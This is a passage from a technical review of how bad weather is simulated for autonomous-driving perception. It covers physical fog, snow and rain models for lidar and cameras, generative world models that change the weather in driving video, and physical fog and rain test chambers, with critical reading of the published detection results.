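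The program keeps the stronger of the two returns. If the object's return is stronger, its point stays where it was, with reduced strength. If the fog's is stronger, the program moves the point to the distance where the fog's return peaks, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2 so that the false points do not form a perfect circle. This reproduces a pattern in real scans. In one foggy recording, false points filled the open side of the road but not the side with a hill, where the nearby ground returned a stronger signal than the fog.

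Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, with and without computed fog, and tested them on 786 scans of real dense fog. The scores are for objects of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Cars, clear training | Cars, fog added | Pedestrians, clear training | Pedestrians, fog added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| PointRCNN | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
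| SECOND | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Part-A² | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| PointPillars | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

AP for cars rose with every detector, while AP for pedestrians rose with three and fell with two. The test scans contained only 28 cyclists, too few to judge the effect on them. An older, cruder model, which Bijelic and colleagues had designed to match measurements in a 30 m fog chamber, gave much of the gain on cars. The new model added a further 0.004 to 0.011. It also had a small advantage in this test, because the team had set the reflectivity of objects so that the computed strengths resembled those in real fog from the same dataset.

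### Snow, wet roads and rain

Snowflakes are large enough to affect a laser beam individually, so *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates each one. It places opaque spheres at random around the scanner, with their number and sizes depending on the snowfall rate. The simulated beam is about 9 cm wide at 30 m. Each flake inside it blocks part of the beam and returns its own echo, and the program again keeps the strongest peak. Unlike fog, which weakens every beam, the snow doesn't change beams that meet no flakes.

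Snow often leaves the road wet, and a film of water reflects the laser away from the scanner like a mirror. The program calculates how much light still returns from the road through a film up to 1.2 mm deep, and deletes any ground point whose return is too weak to stand out from the sensor's noise.

The team tested seven detectors on 1,404 real scans of heavy snowfall, averaging three training runs for each. Training with computed snow and wet ground raised AP for cars by between 0.005 and 0.021. The best detector, PV-RCNN, improved from 0.397 to 0.418, but fell to 0.382 when trained with computed fog instead. Training on one kind of bad weather therefore may not prepare a detector for another. The wet-ground model contributed little, since adding it to the snow helped three detectors and harmed four.

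In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) add rain to camera images by treating near and distant drops separately. Most drops are too far away to fill one pixel, and together they act like thin fog. In rain of 50 mm an hour, about 65% of the light from an object 100 m away still reaches the camera. A particle simulator calculates the paths of the larger drops, and the program draws each one using a library of computer-rendered streaks. A drop gathers light from a 165° field of view, much wider than the camera's, so the program must also estimate the brightness of the surroundings outside the picture.

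Tremblay and colleagues report that this rain lowered detection scores by about 15%, and that fine-tuning on synthetic rain improved detection by 21%. Their physical model leaves out wet surfaces, reflections and clouds, so they also tried adding those with a learned image translator, which is a generative method. Drops on the lens or windscreen need a separate model because they stay in view from frame to frame. Other researchers have simulated them by tracing light through a 3D drop.

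*Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) also describes lidar models for the spray behind other vehicles, including one based on the finding that spray forms clusters. According to the survey, it is difficult to judge how realistic any of these models is. Some researchers compare computed weather with artificial weather in a test chamber. Others call a method realistic if it improves detection in real weather.

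### Clear2Fog on computed fog

Clear2Fog can add matching fog to camera images and lidar scans, using the lidar model by Hahner and colleagues. Mohamed and Huang tested only the images. They took 270,000 clear daytime images from 270 Waymo scenes and made two foggy versions, one with a visibility of 150 m throughout and one that gave each scene a visibility of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 m. They then trained two detectors of different design, Faster R-CNN and YOLOX-S, three times under each condition with different random seeds. The mAP of Faster R-CNN on 150 other Waymo scenes was:

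| Training images | Clear test | 150 m fog | Mixed fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 |
| 150 m fog | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 |
| Mixed fog | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 |

Training on foggy images improved detection in fog but worsened it in clear air, though less so when the fog was mixed. Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on subsets of the data and concluded that varied fog reduces the number of images needed by a quarter. In three of four comparisons, they found no significant difference between a detector trained on 75% of the mixed-fog images and one trained on all the 150 m images. In the fourth, the detector trained on less data was significantly worse, by 0.0085.

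With only three runs per condition, a real difference could easily go unnoticed, as they acknowledge. In the more direct comparison, between the two kinds of fog at the same 75%, mixed fog was ahead by 0.004 to 0.005 in three cases and behind by 0.003 in the fourth. Varying the fog requires nothing extra and probably helps a little, but these results do not establish a saving of a quarter.

### Clear2Fog on real fog

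None of this carried over directly to real fog. On the 1,140 foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, the detector trained on clear Waymo images scored an mAP of 0.0653, compared with 0.0630 for the one trained on 150 m fog and 0.0590 for the one trained on mixed fog. The detector trained on Multifog KITTI scored 0.0597, compared with 0.0603 for the one trained on clear KITTI.

All these scores are very low. A detector trained on only about 800 of the real foggy images reached 0.2553 on the test portion, so fog was probably not the main obstacle. The images also came from different cameras and countries, and different people had labelled them. The lidar experiments avoided these differences by adding fog to clear recordings from the same dataset as the real fog, and their detectors improved. A developer would do well to add fog to recordings from the vehicle's own sensors in the same way. Added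 fog can still help when the cameras differ, as Foggy Cityscapes did with phone and web pictures.

Mohamed and Huang next used the synthetic images as preparation, training Faster R-CNN on them first and then fine-tuning it on the real foggy images. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the network. The usual rate produced negative transfer, meaning that the detectors ended up worse than one that had never seen the synthetic fog. A rate ten times higher removed the loss:

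| First training stage | mAP, usual rate | mAP, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear2Fog, 150 m fog | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed fog | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |
| None (real fog only) | 0.2553 | – |

Larger steps may let the network unlearn more of the features specific to the synthetic images. Scores fell again at twenty times the usual learning rate, and training failed at fifty times.

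The gains over real data alone are 0.0014, 0.0057 and 0.0117, and these are probably overestimates. At the usual learning rate, the pre-trained detectors' scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.009. Mohamed and Huang also compared learning rates on the test set of only about 170 images, and so picked the rate that happened to suit those images. They judged every rate against the same real-only score of 0.2553, but a detector trained only on real fog might also have improved at a different rate. These tests did not include YOLOX-S, so the evidence on real fog comes from one detector and one small dataset.

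The study also lacks a detector trained on the clear Waymo images and then fine-tuned on real fog. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the computed fog or just from training on images of more streets.

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 non-experts 20 pairs of images with synthetic fog, one from Clear2Fog and one from Multifog KITTI, with the same scene and visibility in each pair. The viewers picked Clear2Fog as more realistic in 92.95% of 440 judgements. Yet Multifog KITTI had the higher score after fine-tuning at the tenfold rate, despite being a far smaller dataset.

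To isolate the effect of the airlight, the team added both kinds of fog to KITTI images using distances from Depth Pro, then fine-tuned on real fog. The detector reached an mAP of 0.272 with Clear2Fog's mixed fog and 0.279 with the older airlight method, a difference well within the variation between runs. The better colour did not help the detector, perhaps because a blue tint or an overly bright sky, though it looks wrong to a person, changes little about the outline of a car.

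Accurate distances may matter more than colour. Multifog KITTI scored 0.2357 with its original distances at the usual learning rate, and 0.279 with distances from Depth Pro. If both experiments used the same training settings, the better distances account for nearly all of that difference.

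## Changing weather, light and objects with generative models

A formula that adds fog to a sunny image leaves the shadows on the road and the street lamps off. Generative models learn from real images how shadows and lighting change with the weather. Developers want to reuse the original scene's labels, so the model has to change the weather while keeping every pedestrian, car and lane line in place.

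### Making images from noise and a condition

Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into an image or video in steps. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, use a common version called flow matching. One network compresses a video into a grid of numbers, z₀. During training, the program mixes these numbers with random noise ε,

zₜ = tε + (1 − t)z₀,

and a second network learns to predict the difference ε − z₀ from the mixture, the time t and a condition. Suppose one number in the grid is 0.2 and its noise is 1.0. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the difference is 0.8. Subtracting half of that difference recovers 0.2. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and subtracts a small part of the predicted difference at each step until t = 0.

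The condition can be a text description, a depth map, a layout of boxes and lanes, or a whole recording. At the first step, the rest of the input is pure noise, so the condition is the network's only information about the scene. The network fills in whatever the condition doesn't specify with content typical of its training data.

The developer reuses the labels if the condition is a real recording, or uses the boxes as labels if it is a layout of boxes. Both approaches assume that the output follows the condition, but a condition detailed enough to ensure this may limit how much the weather can change. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoAWG* that a line drawing of the scene preserves details as fine as tree bark but prevents large changes in weather, while a depth map allows large changes but loses the details. Their program uses line drawings only for vehicles, pedestrians and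 signs, a looser sketch for everything except the sky, and depth throughout.

### From image translation to driving world models

Earlier systems translated images with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes foggy images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Unpaired methods such as UNIT don't need photographs of the same street in both clear weather and fog. Their weakness is that the discriminator mainly checks whether an image looks like a foggy photograph. Real foggy photographs contain fewer pedestrians, so a generator may score better with the discriminator by removing some.

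ControlNet made diffusion models controllable by adding a branch that feeds in outlines, depth or a map of object classes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) notes that such models still produce false details in dense traffic. MagicDrive and similar systems also condition the images on road maps and 3D boxes.

Driving world models extend the method to video and generate what a car's sensors would record as the car moves. *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, takes as input a map, 3D boxes and a chosen path for the car.

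### Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, step by step

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline from NVIDIA. It begins with the labels of a real clip (3D boxes, lane lines, road edges, crossings, poles, signs and traffic lights). A program draws these labels from the car camera's viewpoint, producing a video of coloured lines and boxes.

A language model then rewrites a caption of the original clip for seven conditions: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. Its instructions are to change only the weather or the time of day. In one example, the original caption describes a suburban street at night and the rewritten one adds thick fog, a combination that road recordings rarely contain. The snowy version of the same street includes palm trees with snow on them.

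The layout video and the new caption go into a version of Cosmos-Transfer1, NVIDIA's model for generating video from such controls. This version, whose base model was trained on about 20,000 hours of driving, generates 121 frames, or about four seconds, for the front camera. Another model extends the first 57 frames to five more cameras.

Finally, a vision-language model checks each clip for faults such as distorted shapes and objects that disappear partway through. It discarded 3% of the clips. The true share of faulty clips could be higher, because the model is instructed to judge the video without the layout. It therefore can't detect, for example, a pedestrian who was in the layout but never appeared in the video.

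### Effects on lane and object detection

Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, then added either generated clips or copies of the real clips altered with Albumentations, a library of simple image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. The generated clips reused the layouts of the real ones, so they added new weather but no new streets. The table gives F1 scores on 2,800 other real clips.

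| Training clips | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real, plus half as many filtered | 0.548 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Real, plus as many filtered | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real, plus half as many generated | 0.564 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| Real, plus as many generated | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips raised F1 from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and from 0.524 to 0.573 in fog. Simple filters achieved about half of each gain using almost no resources. The gain from generated clips in fog shrank as the amount of real data increased, from about 9% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000.

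Results for vehicle detection were less consistent. The scores below are for fog and use a form of AP that tolerates some error in distance.

| Real training clips | Real only | Plus half as many generated | Plus as many generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, one camera | 0.265 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| 20,000, one camera | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.442 |
| 2,000, six cameras | 0.320 | 0.328 | 0.317 |

With six cameras, training on equal numbers of generated and real clips made the detector slightly worse than training on the real clips alone. On Waymo's dataset, a stricter score that also penalises errors in distance rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with half as many generated clips as real ones, but fell to 0.439 with an equal number. Developers therefore have to tune the proportion of generated clips for each detector. Collecting ten times as many real clips, where possible, helps far more than adding generated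 ones.

Unequal training time can distort comparisons between detectors trained with and without synthetic data. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier studies often trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as long as the real-only detector used for comparison. When they doubled the training on real data alone, the detector reached an mAP of 0.384, compared with 0.371 and 0.381 for detectors that also used synthetic data from two earlier generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive.

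The NVIDIA results may have the same problem if adding generated clips made each pass through the data longer. But the filtered clips would have had the same advantage, so the difference of about 0.02 between filtered and generated clips is a fairer estimate of what the generative model contributed.

### Checking the baseline in *Bridging Clear and Adverse*

Shapiro and colleagues combined all three kinds of generator. They replayed the same drives in CARLA in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness to get matched pairs of images. They used a diffusion model to make some of the images more realistic and to add snow. They then trained DAUNIT, a translation network based on UNIT, and used it to turn real clear-weather images from the ACDC dataset into bad-weather ones.

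A segmentation model called REIN, trained without any labelled images of real bad weather, reached a reported mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 78.57% on ACDC's adverse test images. The method did use 20 unlabelled frames of each condition to match colours. The original REIN's published score is 77.6%, apparently without training on any ACDC images, so some of the retrained model's one-point lead may come from training on ACDC's clear images.

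The number 78.57 also appears in the paper as the baseline's score on clear validation images, so it may be a copying error. The validation results are a better guide, because the baseline there is a REIN model that had already trained on ACDC's clear images:

| Added to the clear training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
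| Simple image filters | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Synthetic images and filters | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

The synthetic images raised the overall score by 1.39 points and the night score by 2.67. Simple filters did as well at night, better in rain and about the same in snow, and neither method helped in fog. The full pipeline outscored the filters almost entirely in clear weather. Real bad-weather images gave much better results in every adverse condition.

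Simpler methods also did better in the object-detection tests. The best synthetic pipeline did not use the diffusion model and reached an AP of 0.339 in bad weather, compared with 0.333 for filters and 0.391 for real images.

### The world models of 2026

Several world models released in 2026 produce rare scenes, but most of their published scores measure how the video looks. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows tigers and horses on the road, as well as driving in rain, snow and fog. It compares its model with others by how closely the statistics of the generated video match those of real video. *Beyond the Camera* (November 2026) forecasts camera, thermal and lidar data together in bad weather.

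*RealWeather*, from August, learns to generate bad weather from real recordings. Nobody has the same drive in both sun and snow, so Ning and colleagues paired 7,000 real bad-weather videos with artificial clear versions. Other models made the first 4,000 clear versions, and a partly trained *RealWeather* made the other 3,000. The network learned to turn each clear version back into the real video, which taught it effects such as wiper movement and spray from tyres. A vision-language model rated the results 4.99 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.82 for AutoAWG. Scores this close to the maximum are weak evidence of which one would train a better detector, and Ning and colleagues did not test any detectors.

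Hu and colleagues added images generated by AutoAWG to the nuScenes training set and raised a camera-only detector's mAP from 0.355 to 0.375. The added images showed only sun, rain and night, because the validation set has no fog or snow. The gain therefore does not measure the effect of the fog and snow images that AutoAWG can also generate.

The largest reported effect comes from *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where the team studied lorries carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of them. The team tuned a world model on those clips and generated 500 new ones, specifying each lorry with a 3D box, a reference picture and a description. Adding these to 50,000 real clips raised a detector's recall on the lorries from 1.0% to 69.7% and barely changed its mAP on ordinary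 objects.

The test set had 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding 1 box to finding 69. With so few real clips, the boxes probably show only a handful of lorries. The result would be much weaker if any of those lorries also appeared in the clips used to tune the generator. The comparison also omits a simpler remedy, training a detector on repeated copies of the few real clips.

### Adding objects that rarely appear

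Developers can add an unusual object to an ordinary street scene by inserting a 3D model. Dream4Drive, by Zeng and colleagues, places the object in a real recording and renders it from every camera. A video model then redraws the scene, guided by the background's depth, surface directions and edges, and adds the missing shadows and reflections. *R3D2* (2025) trains a small diffusion model to blend objects into reconstructed scenes in a similar way.

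Zeng and colleagues added 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones and compared plain pasting with redrawing:

| Training length | Real only, mAP | Plus pasted objects | Plus redrawn objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.361 | 0.401 | 0.407 |
| Double | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.436 |
| Triple | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.445 |

At the normal training length, nearly all the gain came from having the extra objects, however crude they looked. With triple the training, pasting no longer helped, but redrawing still added 0.014. Most of the improvement was on buses, lorries and construction vehicles, which are already classes in the dataset, so the test does not show that the method works for objects the detector has never seen.

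Inpainting can add objects to a photograph without a 3D model. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the road in a photograph, picks a random region of it, and uses a diffusion model to fill that region with an object named in a prompt, such as a sheep. A segmentation model then outlines the new object to produce the label. If it finds no such object, the program rejects the image.

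The team used these images to train three methods that mark unfamiliar objects in street scenes. Researchers usually paste cut-out photographs of objects onto the street instead. The table gives pixel-level average precision after training with pasted objects, then with inpainted objects of the same classes.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies |
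|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.645 → 0.730 | 0.948 → 0.960 | 0.947 → 0.921 |
| RPL | 0.584 → 0.692 | 0.943 → 0.923 | 0.783 → 0.680 |
| RbA | 0.709 → 0.789 | 0.982 → 0.984 | 0.911 → 0.894 |

Inpainting improved every method's results on Lost & Found, which has real objects on streets much like those in the training images, but worsened them on the anomaly set, whose photographs come from very different places. These benchmarks are small, with 100 images in the anomaly set and 327 in the obstacle set, according to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021).

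Crude alterations can also be enough to train a detector. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes a program that erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and looks for differences from the original. Its detector was trained only on altered Cityscapes images. On real obstacles in Lost & Found, it reached an AP of 0.91 when given the true outline of the road and 0.85 when it had to find the road itself.

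The benefit of inpainted objects also depends on the network trained on them. De Jorge and colleagues added animals to Cityscapes and tested on ordinary photographs of real animals. Segmenter reached an mIoU of 92.4%, close to the 94.8% it achieved when trained on real animals. DeepLabV3+, an older network, reached 30.4%, compared with 80.6% when trained on real ones. Segmenter had been pre-trained on a larger collection of general photographs, which probably included many animals.

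### When the old labels no longer fit

Ning and colleagues warn that changing a lane or vehicle invalidates the original labels. If the generator erases a pedestrian but her bounding box stays in the labels, the detector learns to find people on empty road. A pedestrian the generator adds has no box, so the detector learns to ignore her. A prompt can also introduce an unlabeled object, as in an NVIDIA demonstration whose prompt describes a moose crossing a snowy street. A detector trained on that clip would treat the moose as background unless the layout includes a box for it.

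De Jorge and colleagues noticed that inpainting sometimes altered lane markings near the new object, so they restored the original pixels around it. Altered markings are harmless in a test of unusual objects but would matter a great deal for a lane detector.

Developers reasonably reply that real layouts and automatic checks keep such errors rare enough for the data to help. Hu and colleagues tested this by regenerating validation scenes in different conditions and running an existing detector on them with the original labels. The detector's mAP was 0.355 on the real frames, 0.338 on AutoAWG's frames and 0.182 on frames from MagicDrive-V2, an earlier generator that works from boxes and maps. Finer control preserves more of what the labels describe. On the rainy scenes, however, the drop with AutoAWG was larger, from 0.344 to 0.293.

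Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each box in their generated video contained an object of the right class. The model confirmed the class in 90.6% of cases, compared with 95.4% in real video and 82.6% for MagicDrive-V2. The check covered only objects more than 100 pixels across, so it leaves out distant pedestrians, the objects most easily lost in generation.

Training can also reward a model for leaving things in place. Ning and colleagues outlined the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians before and after generation and rewarded overlap between the two sets of outlines, which raised the average IoU from 0.54 to 0.69. For comparison, two equal boxes 40 pixels wide have an IoU of 0.69 when one is shifted about 7 pixels sideways. They did not request new weather when computing the reward, because fog hides objects and the reward would otherwise have favoured fog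 too thin to do so.

Shapiro and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, mixing each diffusion image with the simulator image it came from. The diffusion image had a weight of 0.9 for buildings and sky, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. The objects that matter most to a detector therefore came mainly from the simulator, which made them look less real.

None of these checks covers everything. NVIDIA's filter checks for visual faults without using the layout, and the overlap reward covers only three kinds of object. Wherever the generator's output goes into a test set, a person should compare at least a sample of the images with their labels, especially for small objects in bad weather. Even when a generated image matches its labels, a detector may not respond to it as it would to a real one.

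### Fog without a visibility in metres

Panwar and colleagues could set FogDrive's visibility to 50 m because they computed the fog from a formula. A prompt for "thick fog" does not set a visibility in metres. An operating domain that excludes visibility below 100 m needs test images on both sides of that limit, and a prompt alone cannot guarantee them. *RealWeather* controls the type and strength of weather mainly through text, and its users also cannot specify where snow should lie or puddles should form.

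A developer could estimate the visibility in a generated fog image if the clear original and its distances are available. In the earlier fog example, the contrast between the coat and the wall was 0.15 at 50 m but only 0.05 at 100 m. If a generated image shows 0.15 at both distances, no single visibility fits it. The image may still be useful for training, but it can't count as an example of fog with a stated MOR.

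The generator's training data may also have included very little dense fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite a rate of 0.01%, which would amount to about two hours in 20,000 hours of ordinary driving. NVIDIA chose its 20,000 hours to balance the weather, so they probably include more. Hu and colleagues took their fog images from ACDC, which has only 4,006 images across fog, rain, snow and night. They turned each still image into a short video by gradually zooming in.

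The way developers prepare training examples can affect what a model learns about fog. When Ning and colleagues made clear versions of foggy videos, they instructed the image editor to leave plain sky behind the fog instead of inventing buildings. This prevents false detail, but the clear version may show empty sky where the fog hid a distant street. A model trained on these pairs may hide too little when it adds fog to a real clear recording.

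Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often handle events that are rare in their training data poorly, and propose broad pre-training and balanced driving data as a remedy. Their results in fog give this remedy some support, but a general "foggy" test set does not show how well the model renders a visibility of 50 m. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that steering a generator towards dangerous scenes may produce only a narrow subset of them, and that the field has no standard way to measure their coverage or realism.

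NVIDIA itself has gone back to rendering for some of these cases. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a dataset from the company's Omniverse simulator with scenes that real fleets seldom record, including poor visibility caused by weather and pedestrians who cross in unusual ways.

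## Producing real fog and rain in test chambers

In a test chamber, an operator fills the air with real water droplets, measures the visibility with an instrument and can produce similar conditions again another day. A user can prompt a generative model for thick fog but cannot set its visibility. Much of the published work comes from PAVIN, a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand run by Cerema, a French public agency for transport and the environment. PAVIN's first building was 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2.2 m high. According to *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, half its length was a closed tunnel and half was a greenhouse that staff could uncover to let in daylight.

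### Fog from nozzles

Nozzles in the ceiling spray a fine mist until visibility drops to a few metres. The operator can then let the fog thin out, so that a single run covers every visibility from 7 to 200 m, or add more mist to hold visibility at one level for repeated tests (Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues, 2018, *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain*).

A transmissometer measures the visibility. It sends light across a known distance L and records the fraction T that arrives. Because T = exp(−βL) and MOR ≈ 3/β,

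MOR ≈ −3L / ln T.

If 30% of the light survives a path of 10 m, the MOR is about 25 m.

That reading applies only to the air along the beam. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021) noticed that fog filled PAVIN unevenly because the pump pushed it in from one end. At CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt, the fog moves as it touches the cold floor and walls. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 30 consecutive seconds of data for each visibility level.

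Two fogs with the same visibility can also have droplets of different sizes. Régnier, Kalouguine and colleagues, in *WP3 State of the Art and Inventory of the Existing Situation*, report that natural fog droplets mostly measure 3 to 6 micrometres, while those in CARISSMA's indoor fog are mostly smaller than 1 micrometre. Large droplets weaken visible light and the usual lidar wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nm, about equally. Droplets under a micrometre let more of the 1,550 nm light through, so a lidar at that wavelength could do better in the chamber than in natural fog of the same visibility.

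Kutila and colleagues compared the two wavelengths in PAVIN, using fog with small and large droplets, and found that it weakened both about equally. The two lidars also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a modest effect of wavelength. The clear advantage of 1,550 nm was that eye-safety rules allow much stronger pulses at that wavelength.

### When heavier rain hid less

PAVIN's operators calculate the rain rate by dividing the flow of water by the floor area. One millimetre of rain is a litre per square metre, so 50 mm/h over 100 square metres takes 5,000 litres an hour. They change the rate by adjusting the water pressure and switching rows of nozzles on or off. A disdrometer measures the size and speed of the drops as they pass through a laser beam.

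Montalban and colleagues pointed five lidars at a pale square panel 23 m away and increased the rain from 20 to 120 mm/h. The table shows approximately how many points each lidar recorded on the panel, as a share of its count in clear air.

| Lidar | 20 mm/h | 90 mm/h | 120 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-32 | 80% | under 20% | 100% |
| Ouster OS1-128 | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Livox Horizon | under 30% | 70% | 30% |
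| Cepton 860 | nearly 100% | under 30% | 100% |
| AEye 4SightM | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Four of the five lidars detected the panel perfectly in the heaviest rain, although three of those had barely detected it at 90 mm/h. This was mostly because of the nozzles. At 20 mm/h, the operators used a row of nozzles that made tiny droplets, which hung in the air like fog. At 120 mm/h, they added a different row at low pressure, which made larger drops.

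A rough calculation shows why drop size can matter more than the rain rate. If every drop has diameter D and falls at speed v, rain at rate R puts a volume R/v of water in each cubic metre of air. Drops of that size remove light at a rate β ≈ 3R/(vD), so

MOR ≈ 3/β ≈ vD/R.

At 20 mm/h, the disdrometer mostly recorded drops of about 0.6 mm falling at 1 m/s, which gives a calculated visibility of about 110 m. In rain of 120 mm/h with 1.5 mm drops falling at 5 m/s, visibility would be about 225 m. Visibility at 20 mm/h was probably lower than calculated, because the disdrometer misses droplets under 0.2 mm.

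The disdrometer readings most resembled those of natural rain at 30 and 120 mm/h, where most of the lidars did well. The poor results at 20 and 90 mm/h therefore probably exaggerate how much natural rain at those rates would impair the lidars. A developer needs to know the drop sizes as well as the rain rate to interpret a lidar's failure in a chamber test.

A low ceiling also makes large drops land too slowly. A drop that starts from rest 2.1 m above the floor lands at no more than 6.4 m/s, while the largest natural raindrops fall at about 9 m/s.

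### What the facilities can and cannot make

Régnier and colleagues found seven sites worldwide that are open to outside researchers and can produce weather on demand over an area large enough for road scenes.

| Facility | Fog visibility | Rain, mm/h | Length with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAVIN, France | 10–1,000 m | 20–180 | 30 m, with 50 m planned for the new building |
| CARISSMA, Germany | 20–200 m | 16–98 | 50 m |
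| JARI, Japan | 10–80 m | 30–80 | 200 m for fog, 100 m for rain |
| DENSO, Japan | no fog | 4–50 | 50 m |
| White Sands, US | not given | 13–600 | 22 m |
| Yeoncheon, South Korea (outdoor) | 30 m | 50–100 | 400 m |
| Virginia Smart Roads, US (outdoor) | 3–90 m | 2–63 | 800 m |

The figures are approximate limits. For example, Fadl and colleagues reached a visibility of 8 m at CARISSMA, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists the Korean site as 600 m long.

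Cerema scheduled the opening of PAVIN's new building for 3 October 2024 and promised a larger space, a stable temperature and even lighting. A stable temperature matters because hot, sunny days made it harder to keep the fog steady in the old building.

Of these sites, only DENSO and Virginia can produce rain lighter than 7.5 mm/h, the threshold for strong rain in a French standard cited by Kutila and colleagues. A developer whose operating domain includes moderate rain may therefore have to test in strong rain or wait for moderate rain outdoors.

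The short indoor chambers also suit only very dense fog. If the MOR is 200 m, an object 30 m away keeps 64% of its light, which hardly challenges a detector. Making the fog denser does not fully compensate for the lack of distance. A pedestrian 18 m away in fog with an MOR of 23 m keeps about 10% of her light, the same as a pedestrian 78 m away when the MOR is 100 m. But the nearer pedestrian looks more than four times as tall in the image, so a detector that finds her could still miss the more distant one.

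The outdoor tracks have long sight lines and room for high speeds, but they still depend on natural weather. Virginia's towers can make fog only when the air is cold and still, and the operators do not measure its droplets. Indoor chambers are easier to control but generally have no wind, although White Sands has fans that blow rain at 40 miles an hour. The chambers also lack busy traffic and an open sky to light the fog from above.

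### Recordings made in artificial weather

The staged pedestrian crossings in Seeing Through Fog came from DENSE, a European project that also used PAVIN to test individual sensors. In DENSE's lidar tests, Kutila and colleagues placed a pedestrian target 12 m away. Two 905 nm lidars still recorded about 70% of its points in rain of 55 mm/h. In fog, they detected it intermittently when visibility was 40 m and not at all when visibility was 15 m. A short-range radar did not detect the target even in clear air.

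In *LIBRE*, Carballo, Lambert and colleagues (2020) tested ten lidars in the chamber of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI). They drove at 15 to 25 km/h towards a black minivan, two mannequins in black clothes and some reflective panels. In dense fog, every lidar recorded a ring of false points around their car, and little else was visible except the brighter panels and the road markings.

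In the rain, most of the lidars recorded the water below each sprinkler as a vertical pillar. A detector trained on such scans could learn to ignore these pillars, which never occur on a road, and still learn nothing about natural rain. Carballo and colleagues called for better rain generators. They described what the lidars recorded in bad weather but gave no detection scores.

MuFoRa, the dataset by Fadl and colleagues, has 90 sequences from CARISSMA's indoor hall, with about 36,000 images and 25,000 lidar scans. A ball, a car and a pedestrian dummy stood at ten distances from 5 to 50 m. Ten sequences show thinning fog, 50 show rain at five rates, and 30 are dry, in normal light, dim light or darkness. The team ran the detectors YOLO11 and DETR and recorded their confidence scores for classifying the dummy as a person, ignoring detections that scored below 0.5.

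| Condition | Distance to dummy | YOLO11 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | not detected | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | not detected | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

DETR found the dummy in heavy rain where YOLO11 did not. However, two detectors can be equally confident and still have different error rates. Fadl and colleagues did not report false detections, and the results are for a single dummy, so MuFoRa is more useful for showing where one detector begins to fail than for ranking two of them.

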